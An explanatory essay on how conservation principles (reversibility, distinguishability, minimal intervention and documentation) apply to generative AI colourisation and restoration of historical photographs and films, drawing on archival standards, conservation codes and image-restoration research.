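# Conservation ethics and the AI alteration of historical records

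## Records, copies and the four principles of conservation

Conservation is the care of things that people value for what they show of the past, such as buildings, paintings, manuscripts, photographs and films. Conservators have argued since the nineteenth century over how much a repair may change an object, and most came to accept four principles: a repair should be reversible, distinguishable from the original material, no more extensive than necessary, and documented. Archives, broadcasters and families now use generative AI to colour, sharpen, complete and animate historical photographs, films and documents. These models learn patterns from existing images, sound or text and use them to produce new material. It is unclear how the four principles apply to this work, because the tools alter copies and leave the historical object unchanged.

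Suppose an archive scans a black-and-white studio portrait from about 1910. A crack runs through the sitter's cheek and the focus is soft. A staff member gives the scan to an AI tool, which returns a sharp face in colour, with smooth skin, brown eyes and separate eyelashes, and the archive catalogues the result as "restored". The tool removed the crack, which was damage, but it also added colour that the portrait never had and eyelashes that the lens never resolved, and it made the eyes brown although nobody alive knows what colour they were.

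### Records and their copies

A record is a document, photograph, film or recording that someone keeps as evidence of something that happened. Professional definitions vary in breadth. UN Archives uses the wording of an international records-management standard, which covers information that an organisation or person keeps "as evidence and as an asset" in legal or business dealings. That definition fits the studio's order book better than the portrait. The Society of American Archivists has a broader definition, which includes any stored information that people use "as an extension of human memory or to support accountability".

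The original is the earliest surviving carrier of the record: a negative, a print, a manuscript, or the first file if the record was born digital. The idea of an original is hard to apply to born-digital records. Xie, whom the Society quotes, argued in 2011 that it no longer holds for them because every instance of a digital record is a copy. The portrait's original is easier to identify because it is a physical object in a box.

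The archive makes a preservation master from the original. This is the unaltered, high-quality scan or file that it keeps as its reference copy. The Conservation Center for Art & Historic Artifacts says this copy should be "as true to the original as possible" (CCAHA, 2018). The US National Archives makes such masters when originals are decaying or their formats are becoming obsolete, as with acetate film and analogue sound. According to the National Archives' *Preservation Master* page, these files typically undergo no significant processing or editing. They may also capture more than the content, such as the printing along the edge of a film. Archives take this care because the master may one day have to replace an original that no longer exists.

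An access copy is made from the master for people to view or use. CCAHA describes it as cheap to make and good enough for a reading room. The US National Archives also keeps an intermediate grade, the digital reproduction master. Staff may process it more heavily than a preservation master, and they use it to make files for online access. However, according to the National Archives' *Reproduction Master* page, it is a poor substitute for a lost original.

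Archives already sort their copies by how much processing each may carry, and an AI-coloured portrait clearly belongs with the access copies. The risk is that a technician saves the coloured file over the master. If the negative later decays, the eyes that the AI coloured brown become the best surviving evidence of what the sitter's eyes looked like.

### Authenticity and integrity

The *Archivaria* article *Long-Term Preservation of Authentic Electronic Records* defines an authentic record as one that can be proved to be what it is claimed to be, free of falsification or inappropriate modification. Archivists assess the record's identity (whether the supposed author made it) and its integrity separately. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry on authenticity lists the kinds of evidence they can use, from the age of the ink to the style of the language, and includes a caution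 that an authentic record may still be unreliable. For example, if a war photographer posed the soldiers, the print is an authentic photograph by that photographer but unreliable evidence of what happened in the battle.

Integrity is the quality of being whole and unaltered. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary treats it as a matter of degree. Faded ink and chipped edges reduce a record's integrity only slightly, while a missing page of signatures does serious harm. An earlier glossary from the Society also allows a record to differ from its original state, provided that it is complete and uncorrupted in its essentials. For digital objects, the dictionary adds a much stricter sense from the information scientist Clifford Lynch, in which a file has integrity if it still consists of the same sequence of bits as when it was created.

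The two senses of integrity give different results for the portrait. The old print is cracked but has kept most of its integrity as a record, because the tones around the damage are still the ones that light left on the plate. The AI version looks more complete but has less integrity as a record, because the tool replaced recorded tones across the whole face with computed ones. Its bits could still be intact. An archivist could take a checksum, a short number computed from a file that changes if the file does, and use it years later to confirm that the file had not changed since the tool wrote it. That check is useful, but it doesn't show whether the face resembles the sitter.

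Authenticity depends on what is claimed about an object. Lynch noted that tests of authenticity deal with specific claims and cannot settle open questions about what the object is. If the archive labels the file "colour version made with software in 2026 from negative 112", the file is authentic as described, but labelling the same file "Portrait, 1910" would misrepresent it.

### Restoration, enhancement, reconstruction and fabrication

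Restoration means removing later damage, or filling a loss, to bring back an earlier state for which there is evidence. Closing the crack qualifies as restoration if the crack is narrow and the tones on either side show what lay beneath. The case is stronger if the family owns a second, undamaged print. According to the glossary of the International Council of Museums' code of ethics (ICOM, 2026), museums undertake restoration only when an object has lost part of its significance or function through past alterations or deterioration.

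Colour does not meet that condition here, because the photographer printed the portrait in black and white, so no colour has been lost. Adding it is enhancement, which gives a record qualities it never had, such as colour, higher resolution or smoother motion. Whether a change is restoration or enhancement depends on the record's history, not on the software command. Bringing back the reds in a faded colour print from the 1970s is restoration if the surviving dyes show roughly how much red has been lost.

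A reconstruction is a new depiction, built from evidence, of something no longer recorded or visible. A museum might commission a picture of the long-demolished street outside the portrait studio, based on fire-insurance maps, building permits and a neighbour's memoir. A fabrication is a new depiction that records nothing, but that someone presents as a record or viewers could easily mistake for one. An example is a sepia wedding photograph of the sitter, made with an image generator and posted among the family's genuine scans.

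A reconstruction and a fabrication can be identical pixel for pixel. The museum's street becomes a fabrication once somebody crops off the caption and circulates it as an old photograph. By contrast, colour that the record never had is an enhancement however carefully the archive labels it. A single output can also combine several of these categories. The tool may have restored the cheek, but it enhanced the tone and resolution and invented the eyelashes. Those lashes do little harm in a picture on the wall, but they do more if a researcher crops the face and uses it to identify an unnamed woman in another photograph, because the researcher is then treating invented detail as evidence.

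ICOM's glossary has no entry for enhancement or fabrication, which may partly explain why people call so many images "restored" when the term does not apply.

### From Ruskin to Venice

Nineteenth-century architects had this argument over cathedrals. Eugène Viollet-le-Duc, who worked on Notre-Dame in Paris and the walls of Carcassonne, held that restoring a building meant bringing it to a complete state that might never have existed at any one time. He studied medieval building closely and added what he judged the builders would have done. The English critic John Ruskin had already condemned restoration in *The Seven Lamps of Architecture* (1849) as destruction accompanied by a false description of the thing destroyed. The coloured portrait is a restoration in Viollet-le-Duc's sense, but the model completed it from what it had learned about how faces usually look, without having studied this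 sitter.

The Italian architect Camillo Boito sought rules that would allow repair without the falsehood. His *Resolution of the Third Congress of Engineers and Architects, Rome, 1883* called the monuments of the past "essential documents" of the history of peoples. Architects should therefore consolidate before they repair, and repair before they restore. New parts should differ visibly in material or carry a date. Restorers should photograph the building before, during and after the work, leave copies of the papers with the office in charge of it, and put up a plaque giving the date and the main works. González-Varas Ibáñez (2005), in *Cartas italianas del restauro*, regards the seven points as the first organised code of restoration principles and reads them as an attack on the "stylistic" restoration of Viollet-le-Duc's school. Under Boito's scheme, the photographs also served as an independent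 record against which anyone could check the restorer's work.

Cesare Brandi, the first director of Italy's central restoration institute, gave the rules a theoretical basis in *Teoria del restauro* (1963). Brandi held that restorers must respect a work of art both as something to look at and as something with a history. They could recover the work's potential unity, so long as this produced no artistic or historical forgery and did not erase the traces of time. Additions should be invisible at normal viewing distance but recognizable up close, as with the hatched retouching on Italian panel paintings. Brandi also wanted each treatment to leave later treatments possible.

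A year later an international congress in Venice adopted the charter that most later documents start from. Under Article 9, restoration "must stop at the point where conjecture begins", and any further indispensable work must be distinct from the old. Article 12 requires replacements for missing parts to fit harmoniously with the whole but remain distinguishable from the original, so that the restoration does not falsify the evidence. Article 16 calls for precise documentation of every stage, kept in a public archive where researchers can use it. Under Article 9, the tool's work on the portrait would have had to stop somewhere near the edges of the crack.

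The charter has critics, many of them architects who work in traditional styles. They see its opposition to "false history" as a modernist prejudice that left old towns with jarring additions. The charter also rules out reconstructing ruins in advance and allows only the reassembly of surviving pieces, whereas UNESCO now accepts reconstruction in exceptional cases, where it sustains a cultural practice and is based on full documentation. In 2015, builders finished new versions of the Sufi mausoleums of Timbuktu that attackers had destroyed in 2012. These objections are serious for buildings, which people pray in and live beside, but less so for records. A rebuilt tomb can serve pilgrims even if historians don't consider it authentic, but an archive keeps a photograph mainly because of what it can prove.

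### The four principles

Reversibility is the principle that a later conservator should be able to undo an intervention and recover the earlier state. It protects the object from present mistakes, including those no one can yet see. The Venice Charter does not mention it. The idea owes more to conservators of paintings and paper, who have had to scrape off their predecessors' varnish and glue. Many of them doubt that any physical treatment is fully reversible.

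Distinguishability means that a viewer or examiner can tell the restorer's additions from the surviving original. It protects people who rely on the object as evidence, and it matters most when the restorer is skilful, because a clumsy fill is easy to spot.

Minimal intervention means changing only what the stated purpose requires. It protects surviving material, which is finite, because each treatment puts some of it at risk. It also limits guesswork, because a restorer who does less has fewer gaps to fill from imagination. The principle limits the restorer only if someone has stated the purpose, and a purpose as vague as "make it look better" sets no limit.

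Documentation requires anyone who treats an object to record every intervention and the reasons for it, and to keep that record available. The record helps later conservators, historians and the owner's heirs. It also adds to the object's provenance, the recorded history of where it came from, who held it and what they did to it.

### What the codes now require

American conservators adopted their first standards of practice in 1963 and a code of ethics in 1967. The current version, AIC's *Code of Ethics and Guidelines for Practice*, dates from August 1994 and binds members of the American Institute for Conservation. Guideline 23 covers fills, which it calls compensation for loss. Members should document any fill and make it detectable and reversible. The fill should not "falsely modify" the known character of the object, especially by removing or covering original material.

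A task force that AIC set up in 2022 has proposed a replacement, the draft *Code of Ethics and Guidelines for Practice* (13 February 2025), which drops the word "reversible". The new code that ICOM's general assembly adopted in Paris on 25 June 2026 does not contain the word either.

| Principle | AIC, 1994 | AIC, 2025 draft | ICOM, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Fills "should be reversible" | No such term; methods must support future examination and treatment | No such term; restorers must respect the original material |
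| Distinguishability | Fills "detectable by common examination methods" | Changes identifiable, "when possible", by non-invasive examination | Copies "clearly and permanently marked as facsimiles" |
| Minimal intervention | No treatment at all may be the right advice | Intervention only where agreed to be necessary for integrity, access, appreciation or use | Part of the glossary's definition of preservation |
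| Documentation | "Accurate, complete, and permanent records" of examination and treatment | All decisions, actions and inaction, with reasons | Full records open to the public, except confidential or sensitive matter |

The AIC draft is looser than the 1994 code on detectability, the point that matters most for altered images. It includes the words "when possible" and lets documentation "supplement or complement" detectability, so a written report can make up for a change that is hard to see. Decisions reached with stakeholders can also override standard practice. But the draft firmly prohibits changes that knowingly obscure or falsify an item's provenance, authorship, attribution or cultural significance. Under the draft, practitioners should disclose any use of AI in producing or interpreting documentation. AIC explains in its published reasons for the draft that "shall" marks a binding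 duty and "should" a recommendation that leaves room for judgement. Disclosure of AI and the identifiability of changes both fall under "should".

AIC has not adopted this text. In a candidate's statement for AIC's *2026 Election* (2026), which closed on 31 March, the board director Gregory Bailey wrote that the code and related documents "remain under review" and promised members a say on further drafts. In August 2026, AIC's page for the code still had the 1994 wording, including "reversible". Some of the resistance has come from the conservators who work most closely with historical records. The notice for AIC's *Book and Paper Group Meeting* (2025) reports concerns about the draft among the group's officers and many of its members, particularly those in private practice and in libraries and archives. It does not specify which clauses concerned them.

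Of the three texts, only the ICOM code requires every copy to be marked. The Museums Association's *Icom adopts revised Code of Ethics for Museums* (2026) quotes the association's ethics lead, India Divers, on equipping museum staff for situations "such as AI and the climate crisis", but the code itself refers to digital technologies in general. Under the code, everyone who uses these technologies in museums should consider their "capacity for spreading inaccurate or false information", and museums should present an accurate historical record to the public. The marking rule requires marks to be permanent but is vague about what they should say. A faithful scan of the portrait and the coloured version are both facsimiles, so both would carry the same mark. A visitor would learn from it that the picture is a copy, but not that the brown eyes are a guess.

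All these texts share that weakness because they were written chiefly with objects in mind. The 1994 code defines cultural property as objects, structures and collections, and its rule on fills guards against removing or covering original material. In its reasons for the draft, AIC concedes that earlier versions may have put the object first, and it extends the scope to born-digital material, stories and sounds. However, the draft's rule on reproductions is brief: they should alter the original as little as possible, and practitioners should identify them clearly as reproductions.

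These rules are easier to keep with physical objects than with files. A fill in a painting is a separate layer of different material, which a conservator can often find under ultraviolet light and remove with a solvent. A flattened image file stores the pixels that a model invented in the same grid as those the scanner recorded. The painting also stays in one building with its treatment report nearby, whereas a copy of the portrait can reach thousands of people who don't know that a report exists. The original negative, however, is unaltered, and anyone with access to the archive can go back to it and start again.

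## How generative tools invent missing detail

The AI tool gave the sitter in the 1910 portrait brown eyes because the plate recorded no eye colour and the tool had to output one. Its task was what engineers call an inverse problem, which means recovering the input to a process from its result. Here, the process is everything that happened between the sitting and the archive's scan, and much of it destroyed information.

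### The inverse problem

In the usual notation, the surviving image is

y = A(x) + n

where x is the scene, A is the loss and n is the noise, such as film grain or dust. In the portrait, A covers the soft focus, the emulsion that turned colours into greys, and the crack. Anyone who knows x, A and n can compute y. The reverse calculation has no single answer, because A gives the same result for many different scenes. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, identify this as the root cause of hallucinations, the engineers' term for realistic details that the true image does not contain.

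Researchers who blur a sharp photograph know exactly what they did to it, but nobody recorded how the lens, the chemical bath and a century of storage changed an old portrait. Sun, Yin and Dong (2026), in *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?*, point out that damage in real photographs is mixed, varies across the frame and is often of an unknown type. A restorer who misjudges the damage will correct for the wrong fault.

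A generative model fills in missing detail using what it has learned from other pictures. For example, in *Beyond Fixed Luminance*, Maheshwari, Ali and Balasubramanian (2026) built a colouriser from an existing image-editing model. They took 34,745 colour photographs, made a grey version of each, and mixed a compressed form of the colour version with random noise in varying proportions. From the grey version and the noisy mixture, the network learned to predict the direction from the noise to the colour picture. To colour a new photograph, the program starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction for a few steps, using the grey photograph as a guide. The output should fit the greys and resemble the photographs the network trained on. If those photographs contain more brown eyes than blue ones, brown is the safer output for a sitter whose eyes are a mid-grey smudge.

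### Colour, resolution and motion

Computers usually store a colour as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A standard formula turns them into one grey level:

grey = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

A raspberry red (RGB 200, 50, 95) converts to a grey level of 59.8 + 29.35 + 10.83, or about 100. A bluish green (40, 130, 103) also converts to about 100. There are 16.7 million possible colours and only 256 grey levels, so on average 65,536 colours share each level. Context sometimes narrows the choice. A model that recognises a lawn can colour it green and will usually be right. But people wear dresses in every colour, so the shape of the sitter's dress is very little help in telling whether it was raspberry or green.

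The formula also assumes that the film responded to colour roughly as the eye does, but early orthochromatic film did not register red. Maheshwari and colleagues approximate this film by averaging only the green and blue values. This changes which colours look alike. The raspberry and the bluish green now come out at 72.5 and 116.5, so a viewer could tell them apart, but a strong red (200, 50, 50) and a nearly black green (40, 50, 50) both come out at 50.

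Many colourisers cannot correct the brightness errors of orthochromatic film, because they keep the brightness of the old photograph and add only hue and saturation. One red dress had a true grey level of about 95, but the film recorded 50, and no colour that dark matches the red the sitter wore. These tools therefore tend to suppress reds. The colouriser from *Beyond Fixed Luminance* can raise the brightness, but its users have to include "ortho" in the prompt, so somebody must first find out which film the photographer used. On real orthochromatic plates, its reds look more natural than those of its competitors, though no colour record exists to show whether they are right.

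Invented detail is easier to count in upscaling. Suppose a tool enlarges the portrait fourfold along each side, so that each old pixel becomes a block of 16 new ones. If the old pixel is the average of the 16, the scan provides one value and leaves 15 undetermined. A block of 16 pixels at 100 averages 100, and so does a block with four dark pixels at 40 and twelve light ones at 120. The first could be plain skin and the second an eyelash. For a black-and-white picture enlarged to 1,024 pixels on each side, the scan provides 65,536 values and the model must fill in the other 983,040. Neighbouring blocks help with long, regular features such as the edge of a table, but much less with a lash thinner than one old pixel.

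Film does not record what happens between exposures. At 15 frames a second, the exposures are about 67 milliseconds apart. Converting the film to 60 frames a second adds three computed frames to each gap, so 45 of every 60 frames are computed. If a woman walks steadily past the camera, software can estimate her intermediate positions well. But if a hammer strikes and rebounds between two exposures, neither frame shows the blow, and the computed frames will probably show the hammer hanging still.

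### Realism and accuracy

In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved that, beyond a certain point, making a tool's output more realistic makes it less accurate. They measure inaccuracy, or distortion, as the average difference between the output and the true image. Realism, which they call perceptual quality, depends on how hard it is to tell the outputs as a group from natural photographs. At perfect realism, even an ideal judge could do no better than chance. This definition ignores whether an output matches the original scene, so a program that discarded its input and returned a random genuine photograph would score perfectly on realism.

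Mean squared error is the average of the squared difference between guess and truth. If a lost pixel is equally likely to have been black (0) or white (1), a tool built to minimize this error will fill in 0.5. That guess is always off by 0.5, so its mean squared error is 0.25. But the pixel was never grey, and a picture full of such guesses looks blurred. A tool that picks 0 or 1 at random produces a sharper picture, with pixels that look real. It is right half the time and off by 1 the other half, so its mean squared error is 0.5, twice that of the blurred picture.

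That factor of two holds much more widely. Blau and Michaeli showed that a tool can always reach perfect realism with at most twice the smallest possible squared error. It can do this by choosing at random among the scenes that fit the source, in proportion to their likelihood. Sometimes a realistic output has a smaller error.

Always choosing the single most likely scene does not solve the problem either. Blau and Michaeli added noise to grids of 100 small images, most showing a handwritten digit and the rest blank, then tried to recover the originals. Averaging over the possible digits produced blurs. Choosing the most likely image produced more and more blanks as the noise increased. Only about one in eleven images in their collection was blank, but the blanks were all identical while every handwritten digit was slightly different, so the blank was the most likely single image.

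Realism and accuracy conflict only in tools near the limit of what is possible. A poor tool can improve on both, and for years many did. But when Blau and Michaeli compared the realism and error of 16 tools that enlarge images fourfold, they found none that did well on both. The most realistic tools had a root-mean-square error nearly 1.4 times that of the most accurate, which puts their mean squared error close to the predicted doubling.

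Between the two extremes, developers have a choice. Blau and Michaeli left the exact shape of the curve open, and *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) took up that question. For squared error, *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives the answer as

D(P) = D* + (P* − P)²

D* is the smallest possible error, P* is the distance between the blurred, most accurate outputs and natural images, and P is the distance the developer will accept, from P* down to zero. For the lost pixel, D* is 0.25 and P* is 0.5. A tool that picks at random between a dark grey of 0.25 and a light grey of 0.75 is halfway to realism, but its error is 0.3125, a quarter of the way from the minimum of 0.25 to the 0.5 reached at full realism. The first gains in sharpness therefore add little error, and the last step, from nearly convincing to fully convincing, adds the most.

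Cohen and colleagues proved a related result about uncertainty, measured by how widely the errors spread. Some uncertainty is unavoidable because the loss destroyed information, and a perfectly realistic output has at least twice that amount. This minimum does not depend on the model. Larger models and more training can bring a tool down to it, but only further evidence about the scene can change it.

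### Scores on old photographs and film

Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How far have we gone in Generative Image Restoration?*, ran the broadest recent test that includes historical material. They tested 20 models on 147 good images that they had degraded themselves and 207 images with real damage, including old film frames and old black-and-white and colour photographs. Fifty-six raters from the digital art industry scored the 7,080 outputs. They rated detail and sharpness from −3 (too little) to +3 (too much), and the correctness of objects from 0 to 4. They also gave each picture an overall score from 0 to 4 for how willing they were to accept it as a final result, with 2 as the threshold of acceptability. When raters rescored a tenth of the pictures, agreement was good (0.81 for the overall score, where 1 would be perfect).

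The average overall scores of four of the models show how much results varied with the kind of tool:

| Model | Type | Old film | Old photographs, black and white | Old photographs, colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYPIR | Generative, built for restoration | 2.68 | 2.79 | 2.90 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | General image editor | 1.97 | 2.21 | 2.19 |
| SwinIR | Trained for pixel accuracy | 1.38 | 1.88 | 1.51 |
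| Nano Banana | General image generator and editor | 1.00 | 1.81 | 1.29 |

HYPIR had the highest average of all twenty models, and Google's Nano Banana came nineteenth. Old film, motion blur, low light and surveillance footage were among the hardest kinds of damage because so little information survives. The content of an image affected the results as much as the damage did. Most models did well on animal fur and cartoons, and badly on crowds, small faces, hands and text. HYPIR averaged 2.40 on crowds, and Nano Banana averaged 0.20. These weaknesses matter for archives, whose holdings are full of group portraits, street scenes and shop signs.

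Yin and colleagues also describe a change in how models fail. Older models, including SwinIR, made images too smooth and never added too much detail. Newer generative models often make images too smooth as well, but they can also add whiskers to an animal, railings to a street and wrinkles to a face. A historian can see that a smooth patch holds no information but could mistake an added railing for evidence.

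Settings also had a large effect. The average for one model, SeeSR, on old colour photographs fell from 2.30 to 1.54 when a setting called the conditioning scale was raised from 1.0 to 2.0, though the same change slightly improved its results on hands. If an archive records only the model's name, others won't have enough information to repeat the work.

Nobody has an undamaged version of the real historical pictures, so the raters could compare each output only with the damaged input and their own sense of how things look. A score of 2.79 therefore measures how acceptable trained viewers found the output, not how much of its detail is true.

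Sun and colleagues found that ordinary viewers are even less strict. They asked 20 participants to rate the visual quality of results for 20 images from Nano Banana 2, the successor to the low-scoring model, and four restoration models, including HYPIR. Nano Banana 2 had the highest average rating. It probably did better than its predecessor partly because the model had improved, but the question was also easier, and participants rarely marked a picture down for shifted colours, altered backgrounds or invented texture.

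The same researchers gave the model 12 different prompts and found the trade-off between realism and accuracy within a single tool. One prompt asked for a "clean and detailed photograph" with clear, reconstructed faces, but did not mention keeping to the original. Of the twelve, it scored best on all three automatic measures of how good a picture looks and worst on all three measures of closeness to the true image. Asking for fidelity reduced serious departures from the source, such as inserted objects or badly distorted shapes, from an average of 2 per prompt to 0.5, over 35 test images.

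Both tests date from the spring of 2026. Newer models would probably score higher with raters, but they still would not recover detail that the film never recorded.

### A better-constrained repair

Some damage leaves most of the information in place. Autochromes, the first widely sold colour photographs, are glass plates with a layer of dyed potato-starch grains that filters the light reaching a black-and-white emulsion. When moisture gets in, the dyes bleed into neighbouring areas and leave green spots or stains, a defect conservators call greening.

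Sinha, Kühn and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Restoration of Greening Defects in Historical Autochrome Photographs*, trained a model to remove only greening. With an expert's help, they examined digitised copies of 420 autochromes by Harold Taylor and found 95 with greening and 306 with no visible damage. In the real stains, the red and blue channels had lost much of their strength, while green had changed least and become slightly brighter. The researchers then added artificial stains with the same colour changes to the undamaged images, so they had an unstained original for each stained picture.

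The researchers had a fair description of A, the equation's term for the damage, which had weakened the image beneath the stain without erasing it. The model therefore had to correct colours over outlines that were still visible. Its best version scored 0.972 inside the damaged areas on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical to the true image. A designer who retouched by hand in Photoshop scored 0.946. Photoshop's Generative Fill, which replaces a selected area with new content, scored 0.504 because it overwrote the structure that had survived under the stain.

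A score for a whole image can hide a failed repair. In the same comparison, Generative Fill scored close to the trained model on a related measure over the whole picture (0.991 against 0.998), because most of each picture was undamaged. A supplier who quotes a single score for a whole image may be describing mainly the pixels that the tool didn't change.

Removing greening counts as restoration, like closing the crack in the portrait, but Sinha and colleagues report that their model often leaves bluish tones, misses very small spots and sometimes alters undamaged areas. They have no unstained versions of the 95 plates with real greening to compare with, so the high scores come from tests on artificial stains and apply to real greening only to the extent that the two are alike.

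When part of a photograph is missing completely, such as a corner, a second photograph of the same place can show what the first has lost. In *Time-variant Image Inpainting via Interactive Distribution Transition Estimation*, Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied pairs taken far apart in time, as is usual in archives. A leading tool failed to restore a damaged lion statue even though the other photograph showed it clearly. Their own method combined the pairs better, but no method can overcome two of the difficulties they describe: objects appear or disappear between the two dates, and sometimes both photographs have a hole in the same place. In the second case, neither photograph shows what was there, so the model fills the hole based on what streets generally look like.

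### What checks can show

An archivist can test a sharpened or coloured file without knowing what the original scene looked like, by degrading the file again and comparing it with the source. If a tool has enlarged a scan fourfold, the archivist shrinks the result and checks whether the old pixels come back. If a tool has added colour, the archivist turns the picture grey again. Maheshwari and colleagues did this with their colouriser and measured structural similarity to the grey input. The underlying image editor scored about 0.36 before they trained it for the task, because it tended to change the content of pictures, and between 0.81 and 0.88 afterwards.

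The test is good at detecting when a tool has moved an arm or replaced a face. It is useless for details that the loss erased, because they leave no trace in the degraded copy. The raspberry dress and the green dress both turn the same grey when the colour is removed, so both pass. The test is even less useful for interpolated film, because removing the computed frames leaves only the photographed ones, which match the source whatever the computed frames contained.

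A developer can even build a tool so that it always passes. *Zero-Shot Image Restoration Using Denoising Diffusion Null-Space Model* (2022) gives the recipe for a source without noise:

x̂ = A†y + (I − A†A)x̄

Here x̄ is what the model proposes and x̂ is the final output. A†y is the part of the picture that the source fixes, and I − A†A removes from the proposal everything that would show up in the source. In the upscaling example, A†y copies the old value of 100 into all 16 new pixels. Suppose the model proposes an eyelash, with four pixels at 70 and twelve at 150, which average 130. The formula subtracts 130 from each pixel and adds 100, giving four pixels at 40 and twelve at 120, which average 100. A freckle or a scar, adjusted the same way, would also match the source.

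Many different enlarged pictures can match the same small one. *Text-guided Explorable Image Super-resolution* (2024) uses this freedom to let a user steer the enlarged picture with a written description while still matching the small one. *DM4CT* (2026), a benchmark for medical CT scans, measures how much of an image comes from the scanner's data and how much from the model. Archives could make the same measurement for simple operations such as enlargement, where they know how the full-size image would have been reduced to the small one.

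When archivists do not know A, the process that produced the original record, the test can also reject a correct picture. Suppose a colouriser gave the red dress on the orthochromatic plate its true colour of (200, 50, 50). The modern formula would convert that red to a grey of 95, but the plate has a grey of 50, so the archivist would wrongly conclude that the tool had made a mistake.

Another test is to run the tool several times on the same source. Many generative models start from random noise, so their outputs may differ wherever the source leaves the answer open. If the eyes come out brown, blue and grey in three runs, the archivist has learned that the photograph does not determine their colour. Agreement is harder to interpret. If the lost pixel has two equally likely values, three random guesses will match a quarter of the time, and the shared answer will be wrong in half of those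 cases. Models also reproduce biases in their training data. A tool that colours nearly all dark eyes brown will give the same wrong answer in each run for a sitter whose eyes were dark blue, and a tool with no random step will give the same output every time, whatever the source.

Sun and colleagues ran each of four prompts three times and compared the runs on six quality measures. Only 2 of the 24 comparisons differed significantly, roughly what chance might produce, and they judge the model stable in most cases. But similar scores don't show that the images match, because two different faces can be equally sharp. The exceptions they describe include runs on one source that changed an object's main colour or structure.

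Published scores for colourisers mostly reward a plausible look rather than accurate colour. *Structure-preserving Feature Alignment for Old Photo Colorization* (2025) compares automatic methods by how closely their outputs, as a group, resemble real colour photographs, since the old photographs have no true-colour version. *OmniVR* (2026), a system for archival footage, reports vividness and human votes on naturalness, and cautions that a higher vividness score does not mean more accurate colour. The scoring instructions in *ColorFLUX* (2026) give zero for "color rationality" to pictures with colours that rarely occur in real life, so a colouriser that correctly gave a theatre troupe its bright green wigs would lose marks.

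Checking whether a detail is true requires evidence that the model did not produce. In *CrossTimeEdit*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn recent street views into views of the same places about a decade earlier, with satellite images as a guide to what had changed. They had collected matching views of more than 43,000 locations, so they could give the automated judge the real earlier view when it scored each edit. Without that view, the judge could not tell a plausible building from the one that had stood there. An archive can run a similar trial by degrading intact photographs from its own collection and measuring how often a tool restores them correctly. The resulting error rate for that kind of picture helps in choosing a tool, but it does not show whether any particular face is accurate. For the 1910 portrait, the evidence would have to come from outside the image,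 perhaps from a travel document that lists the colour of the sitter's eyes.

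## Reversibility when the original is never touched

Suppose an archive publishes a colourised portrait with brown eyes, and then a travel document turns up that lists the sitter's eyes as blue. The archive can delete the coloured file and start again from the scan. A conservator who has soaked a crumbling pot in resin cannot undo the treatment so easily. The comparison suggests that AI alteration satisfies the principle of reversibility with no drawback. On this argument, the principle requires only that someone can recover the earlier state, and the archive meets it because the software works on a copy and leaves the original unchanged.

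This argument is sound for a scan in a well-run archive that has also kept the negative, but it is weaker for copies that have left the archive, which are the ones most people see.

### What conservators mean by "reversible"

The term "reversibility" entered conservation in the 1960s, after years of repairs had permanently damaged valuable objects. The first American code told conservators to be guided by a "principle of reversibility" and to avoid materials that might later be impossible to remove safely. Barclay, in *Reversibility*, suggests that the quotation marks around the phrase were an early sign of discomfort with it. Pineda Illera (2025) notes in *Reversibilitat en conservació del patrimoni* that no institution has officially defined the criterion since.

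Barclay, a conservator, argues that no treatment at the workbench is truly reversible, because removing an adhesive does not return an object to its previous state. Laboratory results partly support this. In *Criteria for Treatment*, Appelbaum (1987) cites a test in which researchers impregnated modern earthenware with an acrylic resin and then washed it in acetone for eight hours. About half the resin stayed in the clay. More of the resin came out of decayed wood. In experiments that Schniewind describes in *On the Reversibility of Consolidation Treatments of Deteriorated Wood with Soluble Resins*, extraction reduced resin levels from between 21.5 and 27.7 percent to 6 percent or less. The lowest reading was slightly below zero, which suggests that the solvent had also removed some of the wood itself.

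Even a treatment that can be cleanly removed can leave lasting changes. In *The Transactional Nature of Heritage Conservation*, Muñoz-Viñas describes work on 29 film posters from the 1920s and 1930s that damp had badly distorted. The conservators wetted the posters, lined them with Japanese paper and mounted them on canvas, using an adhesive weak enough to let the poster and canvas be gently pulled apart. But the treatment also lengthened the posters by about 5 millimetres and removed their original creases. Muñoz-Viñas still considers it a success because the gains were much greater than the losses.

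Appelbaum proposed a more practical definition, under which a treatment is reversible if a later conservator can return the object to a state where "our treatment choices are as broad as they were" before. Some treatments, such as injecting gelatin under flaking paint, fail even this test because nobody can remove the gelatin afterward. For such cases Appelbaum suggested a weaker standard, "re-treatability", which a treatment meets if the next conservator can treat the object again with the same material or a different one. The 2025 draft code from AIC comes close to this standard by requiring methods to support future treatment.

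*Contemporary theory of conservation*, also by Muñoz Viñas, lists reversibility among the classical notions under attack and describes newer theories that judge treatments by an object's function, use or value instead of by truth. A critic's reply, *Is a New Restoration Theory Really Necessary?*, calls this view strongly relativistic. For records, the two sides are closer than they seem, because a record's function is to be evidence of what happened.

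Digital copying is more reversible than any of these physical treatments, because a technician can alter or delete an exact copy of the portrait scan and leave the master as it was. But nobody can reliably recover the scan from the altered file alone. Turning the picture grey again will recover the old greys only if the colouriser didn't change the brightness. The tool has also overwritten the crack, and sharpening may have replaced the soft tones of the face with detail that no simple calculation can remove.

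If a technician in 2035 had a much better tool but only the 2026 file, the tool would treat the invented eyelashes as part of the source. So by Appelbaum's definition, the coloured portrait is reversible only as long as the scan survives.

### When the original is gone

In many programs, the ordinary Save command overwrites the open file, so an archive could lose a master scan by editing it with an AI tool. For now, this risk is inferred from how files work. There seem to be no well-documented cases of an archive losing a master this way, although an institution that overwrote a scan by accident might not notice for years.

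Originals disappear for other reasons, and people then rely on whatever copies exist. NASA concluded in 2009 that it had probably erased the original telemetry tapes of the Apollo 11 moonwalk to reuse them, and hired a company to enhance the best surviving television copies. Nicholson Baker's *Double Fold* (2001) describes how American libraries microfilmed newspapers and then discarded the bound volumes. Having copies gave the libraries a reason to think they could do without the originals. A family could easily reason the same way about a cracked print once everyone has a sharp, coloured version on their phones.

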